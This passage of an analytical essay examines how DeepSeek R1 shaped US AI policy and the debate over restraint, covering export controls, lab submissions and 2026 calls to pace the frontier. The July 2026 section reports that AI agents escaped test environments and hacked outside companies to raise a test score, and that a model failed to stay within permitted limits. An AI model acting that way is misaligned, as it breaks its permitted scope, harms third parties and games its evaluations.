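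The repeal changed the law as well as the tone, because Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share their safety test results. Trump formally reported the repeal to Congress in March, in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025).

Three days after the repeal, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to suspend or rewrite anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way, and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. The order didn't mention China or DeepSeek. Trump had used similar language before, in a February 2019 order titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

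Trump signed both orders before the crash, but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published them afterwards, on 28 and 31 January. Anyone who goes by the publication dates could get the sequence wrong.

### The "wake-up call"

At a dinner in Miami on the evening of the crash, Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek's release was a wake-up call for American industries, which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". His comments on DeepSeek take up a few paragraphs of the 20-page transcript, the Trump administration's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025).

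Trump sounded less alarmed in the rest of the passage. He said he had been reading about a faster and much cheaper Chinese method of AI, and added that nobody really knew if the reports were true. He considered the news "a positive" because American companies could do the same: "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less". Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) contrasted his reaction with that of House Speaker Mike Johnson, who criticised China.

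Much like the investors who had sold Nvidia that day, Trump first concluded from DeepSeek that AI might cost less than expected. He announced no new AI policy in response, but DeepSeek gave him another reason for a policy he already had. Just before turning to China, he mentioned the repeal of Biden's order, which he had signed a week earlier.

In the same speech he promised tariffs on foreign computer chips to bring factories back from Taiwan. American labs depend on chips made there, so a tariff could have raised their costs in the competition he wanted them to win. He did not connect the tariffs to the AI race, which suggests that the race was not yet guiding his trade policy.

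Three days after the crash, the law firm Mintz (2025) argued that DeepSeek called the administration's hands-off approach into question. It reported that lawmakers and companies wanted tighter export controls on chips and clearer federal standards for AI. It was reasonable to expect tighter controls, since a government that fears a rival can try to hold it back as well as lift rules at home. Over the next year the administration kept deregulating at home but repeatedly changed its mind about whether to hold China back.

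### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

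Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill a new industry, that restrictions would unfairly benefit established companies, and that European rules burdened American companies. He called the United States the leader in AI and said the administration planned to keep it that way. He presented the coming action plan as a product of Trump's January order. He did not mention DeepSeek in this part of the speech, although his language sounds like a direct response to a rival that had just caught up.

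Vance said "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The description fits what critics said about DeepSeek's chatbot, but Vance called the behaviour "hardly new".

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in 2024, was in Paris for a related event. He wrote in *Emergency blog post* that the speech's main themes, including the warnings about overregulation and the commitment to American leadership, were roughly what people had expected. This supports the view that Vance was presenting existing policy, but doesn't prove it, because people may already have taken DeepSeek into account by February. Brundage was also pleased that Vance had discussed AI security, so the speech was less dismissive of risk than its best-known sentence.

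The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not join more than 60 countries in signing the summit's statement, and described a three-way rift in which Europe was tightening its rules while America loosened them. Britain didn't sign either, as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) noted, but its objections differed from Vance's. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity and did too little to address national security. Three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, citing mainly the need to focus on crime and national security.

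The European Union later moved some way towards the American position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the postponement became law in July 2026. DeepSeek is not needed to explain this shift, because Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had already told the Commission in September 2024 that heavy regulation was harming Europe's competitiveness.

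### OpenAI's proposals

The White House asked in February 2025 for public comments on the action plan by 15 March, according to Just Security. OpenAI's comments, submitted two days before the deadline, are the clearest attempt to use R1 in an argument about regulation.

OpenAI (2025) did not present R1 as a technical leap. It wrote that R1's reasoning was at best on a par with several American models, but that the release was noteworthy "as a gauge of the state of this competition". America was ahead, OpenAI argued, but "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". From there it reasoned as follows:

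1. The Chinese government can quickly direct data, energy, talent and money into AI.
2. American states are considering hundreds of AI laws of their own. OpenAI counted 781 bills that year.
3. States can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
4. The laws would therefore weaken America in the competition, and the federal government should override them.

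In place of state rules, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership. Companies that chose to share information about their models with the government would be protected from state laws, including those on "frontier model security". OpenAI gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such a law. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A leading lab was using a Chinese competitor to argue against binding safety rules, which fits the claim that R1 weakened the case for restraint.

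The weakest part of the argument is the link between the narrowing lead and the laws. The 781 bills were proposals, and SB 1047 never took effect. DeepSeek had caught up while American labs faced very few binding safety rules, so state laws can't explain why the lead was shrinking. Future laws might slow the labs, but OpenAI would need to show that the delay would be long enough to matter.

OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law, but its known funding came from the hedge fund that owned it, so the labels fit poorly.

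Most of the requests predated R1. OpenAI told the White House that its proposals came from its Economic Blueprint, first published on 13 January 2025, and that it had updated those on copyright. It had also opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. R1 therefore strengthened OpenAI's case for policies it already wanted.

Anthropic used R1 to argue for more oversight rather than less. In its own submission, The Decoder reports, the company focused on biosecurity and warned that R1 would provide information about biological weapons. It cited this in support of government testing of powerful models and tighter controls on chips.

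### The renamed institute and the action plan

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose tests of DeepSeek's models are covered in the previous section. In March, OpenAI had suggested turning the institute into a single point of contact for AI companies and having it check foreign models for back doors. The department gave CAISI similar tasks. This may reflect OpenAI's influence, or only that both shared common American worries about Chinese technology.

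The new name was a clear signal, but the legal change was small. Like the institute before it, CAISI tested American models through voluntary agreements with their developers and worked on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. Trump's January order had required it within 180 days, by 22 July, so DeepSeek did not cause the plan or determine its date, though it may have influenced the contents. The plan encouraged American open-weight models and directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese ones, which led to the published tests of DeepSeek. But the government had begun to favour open weights by July 2024, when Biden's Commerce Department recommended monitoring their risks and not restricting them for the time being.

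In a later submission, from October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan and praised the administration for recognising that America's lead depends on "chips, data, talent and energy".

An action plan can direct federal agencies, but overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, as OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote. In July 2025 the Senate instead voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California then passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but New York's governor signed a law similar to California's about a week later.

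By the end of 2025, the labs no longer had to follow Biden's reporting rule, but they had new duties under the laws of two large states. Those duties were not apparent from American policy speeches alone.

### Whether R1 discredited export controls

Since 2022 the United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Both supporters and opponents of these controls used DeepSeek as evidence. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that its releases made the controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. His argument has four steps:

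1. Greater efficiency does not reduce the need for chips, because developers use the savings to train better models.
2. AI that surpasses almost all people at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027.
3. American companies will have that many chips, while China can get them only if the controls fail.
4. The controls therefore decide whether China has such AI too, or whether the United States and its allies have it alone, at least for a time.

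The first step has held up well. The second is a forecast. The third is plausible because smuggling thousands of chips is much easier than smuggling millions. The fourth is the most doubtful, since China might steal the finished model instead of training its own. But China would still need a great many chips to run a stolen model for millions of users or use it for research, so the controls would limit what it could do with the model.

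Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion that same week. It argued that American engineers had so much computing power that they felt little pressure to use it efficiently, while Chinese engineers had less and found better methods "as a direct result" of the controls. Once China can make its own leading chips, it will have both computing power and efficient software. Brookings added that the controls were already leaky, because a black market supplied restricted chips and Chinese companies could use chips located in other countries.

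A short calculation shows what the Brookings argument requires. Suppose that the controls divide the computing power available to Chinese developers by $k$, and that the shortage makes them $s$ times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Their effective computing power then changes by a factor of

$$\frac{s}{k}$$

The controls backfire only if $s$, the factor by which the shortage raises Chinese developers' efficiency, is greater than $k$, the factor by which the controls cut their computing. If the controls cut Chinese computing to a quarter, the shortage would have to make developers more than four times as efficient. Improvements that would have happened anyway don't count.

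Some of DeepSeek's improvements clearly came from the controls. For example, its scheduling of data traffic made up for the H800's slow connections. But V3's mixture-of-experts design, which accounts for nearly all of its advantage over Llama, came from elsewhere. Sanderson and colleagues trace its use in language models to work published in 2017 and 2022, much of it by Google researchers, who were not short of chips. So $s$ was probably well above 1 for a few techniques and close to 1 for the most important one.

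DeepSeek also published its methods. If American labs can adopt them, they become more efficient too, and China remains behind by the factor $k$. American labs may gain less from techniques designed for slow connections, but publication still makes the controls less likely to give China a relative advantage.

Sanderson and colleagues offer a more moderate version of the Brookings view. They argue that controls can't stop improvements that work at any scale, but could slow those that pay off mostly in large training runs, such as mixture-of-experts. Their argument fits the record since R1 better than either simpler position, because Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier without leading it.

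The price of using Moonshot's K3, released in July 2026, is some evidence against the Brookings argument. If scarcity reliably produced efficiency, K3 should have been cheap to use. According to Taboga, running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, only 29 percent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same tests cost $640 on Grok 4.5 from xAI, an American company with an enormous supply of chips. The comparison is rough because Grok was a somewhat weaker model and prices include a profit margin that outsiders can't see. Moonshot also stopped taking new subscribers for lack of capacity, which suggests that computing power was a real constraint, though Taboga doesn't attribute the shortage to export controls.

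Both sides had conflicts of interest. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, and Brookings discloses donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, though it states that donors do not influence its findings.

The dispute matters for safety because a leader with a larger lead can take more care. In the simple race model, the leader's safety is $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Controls that increase the lead by half make the race safer if enmity stays the same, but the benefit disappears if enmity also rises by half. Neither Amodei's argument nor the Brookings one accounts for the effect of controls on enmity.

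### From the H20 to the H200

The administration followed neither argument for long. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules and that Amodei wanted banned. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

In December Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share. The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20 and is better than any American chip Biden had allowed China to buy. The Commerce Department put the change into its licensing rules in January 2026.

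Supporters of these sales also appealed to competition. They argued that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese developers would keep them dependent on American technology and leave the Chinese chipmaker Huawei less money to improve its own products. Because the wish to beat China could justify both a ban and its reversal, it is difficult to attribute any single decision about chips to DeepSeek, even though both sides cited it.

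The permission did not lead to a rush of sales, partly because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments responded to DeepSeek most directly by restricting its use. On 4 February 2025, Australia ordered its government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices, citing a security risk. Texas had banned the app from state devices a few days earlier. Both decisions count as responses to DeepSeek because they came after the crash, named the company, and had no earlier version.

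The bans make most sense for the app, which sends what users type to servers in China. A government office that downloads R1's weights and runs them on its own computers sends no data to DeepSeek. It would still face other risks, including weak safeguards. In its submission, OpenAI also raised the possibility that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models.

In June 2025, some members of Congress introduced a broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep federal agencies from using AI developed in China and a few other countries, with some exceptions. Congress has not passed it.

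These measures strongly suggest that DeepSeek affected policy, but they are only weak evidence that it made the race more dangerous. A ban on a competitor's product gives an American lab no reason to shorten its tests. If anything, it slightly reduces the pressure on the lab by keeping some of its customers from switching.

### The accord of September 2026

The administration was still using competitive language in September 2026, when several heads of American labs were calling for slower development. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. But on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

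The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It resembles OpenAI's March 2025 proposal that companies cooperate with the federal government without binding safety rules, but unlike that proposal, it does not exempt them from state laws. Trump had rejected the idea of slowing down but accepted that the companies needed somebody to check on them.

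## Whether the case for restraint became weaker

In March 2025 OpenAI cited DeepSeek to argue that the federal government should override state AI laws. Others cited it to argue against slowing down at all. These arguments concern different kinds of restraint, and a cheap new competitor doesn't affect every kind in the same way.

| Who holds back | Example | The problem if outsiders can catch up cheaply |
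|---|---|---|
| One lab | Anthropic's old promise not to train a model without adequate safeguards | The lab loses its place, and someone else builds the model anyway |
| Several labs, by agreement | A joint pause once a model crosses a danger threshold | Every newcomer is a company outside the agreement |
| One country, by law | California's SB 53 | The law can't bind a developer that stays abroad |
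| Several countries, by treaty | A pause that the United States and China both sign | Each government has more developers to watch |

### The argument that restraint defeats itself

Set out in premises, the case against restraint after R1 runs like this:

1. Matching the frontier has become cheap.
2. Less careful developers will therefore soon reach any capability that a careful lab reaches.
3. If the careful labs slow down, the others will get there first.
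4. That would be worse than a race.
5. So careful labs that slow down make the world more dangerous.

Amodei accepted much of this in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after his essay on export controls. He recalled that opponents of American AI legislation had warned that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he called their argument "absolutely correct". He thought that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, because the technology was worth so much to their economies and armies. Jack Clark's remark about a "one-way ratchet" is related, because nobody can take back a published model. Lovely wrote more generally that "fast-followers" can match the leaders' capabilities faster and at lower cost.

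The mood changed after R1, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Before its release, at least four American companies were at the frontier, and apparently no Chinese company was. Afterwards, many people called on the government to make sure that America won the AI race.

But the argument is older than R1. Amodei was describing a debate about laws proposed over the previous year. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". That was one day after R1's release and six days before the crash. In an essay against safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had also named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI. R1 gave existing opponents of restraint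 a striking new example, and it seems to have persuaded others that the example was typical.

### What followers take from the leader

The premise that matching the frontier is cheap creates a problem for the rest of the argument. If followers catch up quickly because they learn from the leader's models and methods, they should slow down when the leader does.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to quantify this dependence, which it calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A follower can draft by distilling the leader's models, copying research ideas already shown to work, or waiting a few months and buying training data for a fraction of what the leader paid.

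The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese models have trailed by about seven. The institute estimates that distillation accounts for about 6.5 months of the difference, although it had little evidence to calibrate this figure, and some of that evidence came from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1.

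The same figures can be used to estimate how much of their lead American labs might lose by giving up computing power. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the lead grows evenly with each doubling, each is worth about 3.25 months. If American labs gave up half their computing power, their 13-month lead would shrink to just under 10 months. If distillation still recovered either 6.5 months or half of the remaining lead, they would be 3 to 5 months ahead, down from 6.5.

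Dependence can also be written as a small model. Let $G$ be the lead in months and $v$ the leader's pace, where 1 is today's pace. The follower advances at a pace $a$ through its own work, and closes a further fraction $k$ of the gap each month by drafting. Then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = v - a - kG$$

Suppose the lead is steady at seven months and half of the follower's progress comes from drafting. Then $a$ is 0.5 and $k$ is about 0.07. The table compares this case with the usual assumption that the follower keeps its present pace whatever the leader does.

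| Leader's pace | Lead after a year, follower unaffected | Lead after a year, half of follower's progress from drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 months | 7 months |
| Three quarters | 4 months | 5 months |
| Half | 1 month | 3 months |
| Complete stop | 5 months behind | about 1 month behind |

Drafting makes only a small difference over a year if the leader slows a little, and it doesn't preserve the lead if the leader stops. It matters mainly in the long run, because the lead shrinks but never disappears as long as the leader moves faster than the follower could alone. This result is sensitive to the assumption, chosen for illustration, that the follower could manage half of today's pace alone. A follower that could manage 80 percent would overtake a leader that cut its speed in half.

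One reply is that Chinese labs are resourceful and would make progress on their own. The ChinaTalk article casts doubt on this, since labs with little computing power can test fewer ideas. That reasoning is fair for labs on average, but it is less reassuring about a single company with one good idea, which is roughly how most people saw DeepSeek in January 2025.

A more damaging reply is that followers can learn from any leader, so a lab that slows down alone doesn't slow them. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI carried on, DeepSeek would learn from OpenAI. Followers' dependence on leaders therefore supports a rule that covers all the leading labs, but gives almost no support to a promise by one of them. After K3's release, mtslive suggested in *America First* that coordination among American labs might be enough to slow open models elsewhere too, but called this speculation.

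The labs are also trying to end the dependence. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that people hired to attack its defences now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. If these measures hold, the American lead should grow, but the remaining Chinese progress would be homegrown, so an American slowdown would restrain it less. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures.

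A lab can also finish a model on time and release it late. Chinese developers then wait longer to learn from it, so a six-month delay might shrink the true lead only slightly or not at all. But delaying release does not protect against accidents inside the lab. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were running on a model the public had never used.

### How much of a lead there is to spend

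Amodei still thought in 2025 that caution might be possible. He told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make its systems safe. He preferred to gain that lead by holding the rival country back with export controls rather than by accelerating, because acceleration leaves less time to be careful. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

Amodei's example is a good answer to the claim that rivalry rules out restraint, but its two-year lead was hypothetical. The ChinaTalk article adds two months to the measured seven for the time American labs keep their best models to themselves, which gives a lead of nine months. A quarter of that, the same share as in Amodei's example, is about ten weeks.

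By September 2026 Amodei was hoping for more time, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that slowing down might win "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. According to the summary in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he also said in that essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A lead of seven to nine months is too short for a delay of a year or two, unless controls on chips make the lead much larger or the followers slow down as well.

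Amodei's plan can just about work in the drafting model, where followers' progress depends partly on the leader's. If a dangerous capability is a year away and the leader halves its pace, it will reach that capability in two years and still be about five weeks ahead. If followers didn't depend on the leader and kept up their present pace, they would overtake it after 14 months. The plan therefore relies heavily on followers' dependence on the leader, which Amodei's own company is working to reduce.

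### Whether coming second is worse than racing

Suppose that slowing down does raise the chance that China takes the lead. That isn't yet a reason to race, because one has to weigh it against the danger avoided. If slowing down lowers the probability of a disaster by $\Delta d$ and raises the probability of a rival's lead by $q$, and if a rival's lead is $h$ times as bad as the disaster, restraint is worth it when

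$$\Delta d > q\,h$$

For example, if restraint lowers the risk of disaster by five percentage points but raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 points, restraint is worthwhile as long as a Chinese lead is less than a quarter as bad as the disaster.

Amodei would put $h$ high. He wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, meaning the risks that an AI does not do what its makers intend. If the projects avoided those risks, he wrote, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. The published tests of DeepSeek's safeguards lend some support to the worry about carelessness but provide little evidence about the military threat.

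Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the rest of his case without arguing for it. He points out that a country can lead in benchmark scores and trail in robots or factories, and that drones need minerals, engineers and supply chains as well as software. He also accuses Amodei of treating AI as an obedient weapon when China has it and as barely controllable otherwise. That charge isn't quite fair, since the passage he quotes puts the alignment risks before the military ones.

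His point about Beijing's reaction is harder to answer. If Chinese leaders expect America to gain an overwhelming advantage, they may act before it does, by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI projects. A larger lead can then increase the danger it was meant to reduce. One could reply that a narrow lead also has dangers, which Amodei described in 2025. Neither he nor Amodei shows which danger is larger.

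How much $q$ rises depends on the kind of restraint. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing. If that means American labs would move 2 percent slower, they would lose about a week a year. The estimate comes from someone who favours such rules, but even five times that delay would leave most of a seven-month lead in place after the first year. The argument from R1 therefore has some force against a long halt by one country, but very little against the safety plans and incident reports that OpenAI used it to oppose.

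### One promise or a common rule

If newcomers can catch up cheaply, a lab that holds back alone gives up more and achieves less. A common rule also becomes more valuable, because without one, competition puts careful labs at a disadvantage. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI together, so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions. He saw "Hobbesian international anarchy" between the United States and China, with no authority above the two. He thought treaties might make things 10 percent safer and that governments should seize that improvement.

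He also defended voluntary restraint with an argument that holds even if new competitors can enter the market cheaply. If one company behaves much better than the rest, regulators have a reason to act against the others, so even the threat of a law can improve conduct. That threat works on American companies, but DeepSeek has less reason to fear Congress.

Agreements among labs also have a legal problem. Felstead lists a joint pause, triggered when a model crosses a safety threshold, as one way labs could cooperate, but also lists limits on output as an antitrust risk. Competitors who agree to produce less usually do so to raise prices, and a court might disregard the labs' good intentions. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024, before R1. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) doubt that the labs need an antitrust exemption and call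 the industry's request for one "a ruse".

Cheap entry makes compliance with any common rule harder to check. If each of four developers independently has a 95 percent chance of following a rule, there is an 81 percent chance that all four will. With ten developers, that chance falls to 60 percent. Some training runs are also now small enough that an inspector could easily miss them, as a run the size of R1's reasoning stage could be hidden among a large company's other computing.

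A rule that slows the leading AI companies doesn't have to cover everyone who can copy their models. Reaching a new level of capability first still takes far more computing than following, so the companies that would have to slow down are few and own enormous data centres. A rule to stop existing capabilities from spreading would have to reach every competent team with a downloaded base model. R1 badly hurt the prospects of stopping that spread, but did much less harm to the prospects of slowing the leaders. Pause AI, one of the most radical campaign groups, asks for an international treaty that includes China rather than a halt by the United States alone, according to its published answers quoted by Astral Codex Ten.

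### The race as a story

Some critics reject the idea that there is a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in 2018 that talk of a race can help bring one about, and Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. A government that believes its rival is racing will speed up, and the rival will take this as proof that it was right to hurry. In the race models, how much care a leader takes depends on how far ahead it believes it is, so a story about a race can do harm even if it is false.

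Transformer notes that the technology companies that promoted the story in Washington also gained from it. Wang's advertisement came with a five-point plan. A company that wants lighter rules or government contracts has a strong incentive to describe its competitors as a national threat, and R1 made that description easier to believe.

A claim can be true even if someone profits from it, and the rivalry between the two countries is real. The United States restricts chip sales, China restricts exports of the rare earths that American weapons and electronics need, and Chinese labs release strong models a few months after American ones. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that both countries see AI as one of the most important arenas of strategic competition, if not the most important.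 Critics can fairly dispute the further belief that the race has a finishing line and that whoever crosses it first wins everything. Without that belief, coming second by a few months is a commercial loss and a security problem, but it is hardly a reason to skip a safety test.

The story also affects whether the two sides can negotiate. In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He suggested talking about shared vulnerability, as the superpowers did in the Cold War arms talks. He conceded that Amodei may be right about the threat, but objected to leading with it.

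### July 2026

Employees of the leading AI labs proposed restraint in July 2026 even though the labs had a close Chinese rival. They published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" twelve days after Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, all from companies that build frontier models. The number had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

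Frontier lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, but left open when to use them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the request as a company. OpenAI expected that "the world" would need to pace AI at some point, and wanted to develop the means together with other labs and the open-source community. Leaving that community out would make little sense, since its members have copies of models as capable as R1 and better.

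According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July, between K3 and the statement, that its own agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face (a site where developers share models). They did it to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

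OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a further pause, in which the company stopped some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI was again pausing training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

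Single labs with strong competitors made these decisions, and R1 was supposed to have made that kind of restraint pointless. The restraint was also short or partial, and it followed failures that no company could comfortably ignore. A lab that can't keep its agents out of other people's computers has self-interested reasons to stop.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His stated reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

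- Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

He also said that a pause "made little sense" when others proposed one in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This reason did not involve China or cheap competitors, and it no longer applied by 2026 because the models had improved.

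His plan still lets democracies slow down only by the size of their lead over China. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. NDTV reports that he wanted the lead to be "as large as possible", and notes that he and Trump agree on this. In May, four months earlier, Anthropic had published a paper insisting that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. His plan is consistent with that paper if democracies first widen their lead and then use it to slow down, an approach he had described to ChinaTalk in 2025.

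China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within two days, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-run Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The reaction is understandable, because a proposal that asks a country to cooperate on safety while accepting a permanent shortage of chips offers it little.

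Critics in the United States objected to Anthropic's slowdown plan for different reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI wins", thought it would help China. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that it would help Anthropic, because young companies could not afford to comply with the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but didn't want the industry to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

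Karpf's observation affects how strongly the calls for restraint count as evidence. A leader gains more from a common speed limit than a follower does, because the limit preserves the companies' ranking. Alberto also thought China was too far behind for pacing to endanger America's lead. On that reading, the labs called for restraint partly because it did not threaten their position, and R1's effect had faded along with the fear of being overtaken. But K3 had revived that fear only weeks before, and Amodei would hardly have needed a limit tied to China's position if he had stopped worrying about China.

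The incidents explain the change better. In the 2025 interview, Amodei had said that a truly convincing demonstration of danger might change the two governments' calculations, and that people who wanted a pause should make finding such evidence their "number one task". He had in mind evidence of a threat to civilisation. The attack on Hugging Face fell short of that, and it didn't persuade either government to slow down. But it did lead Amodei to give the risk more weight than the competitive pressure, which was still there.

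### After the first essay

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned from voluntary steps to legislation. He proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, the reverse of what OpenAI had asked for in March 2025, when it used DeepSeek as its example. He also welcomed the new US-China hotline for AI incidents, while still supporting export controls.

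thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied in December that American labs were far enough ahead of China to afford reasonable precautions, and that there were other ways to hold China back. He was less pleased with the embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had let them in, he wrote, but had not given them the full access of an employee, partly because the labs had trade secrets to protect. If so, competition had got in the way of even the step that Anthropic could take alone, though the competitors it most wanted to keep its secrets from may well have been American.

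Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His others were the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, neither of which depends on DeepSeek. thezvi asked him to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant country. If he would not, Chinese competition is not his main objection to a pause.
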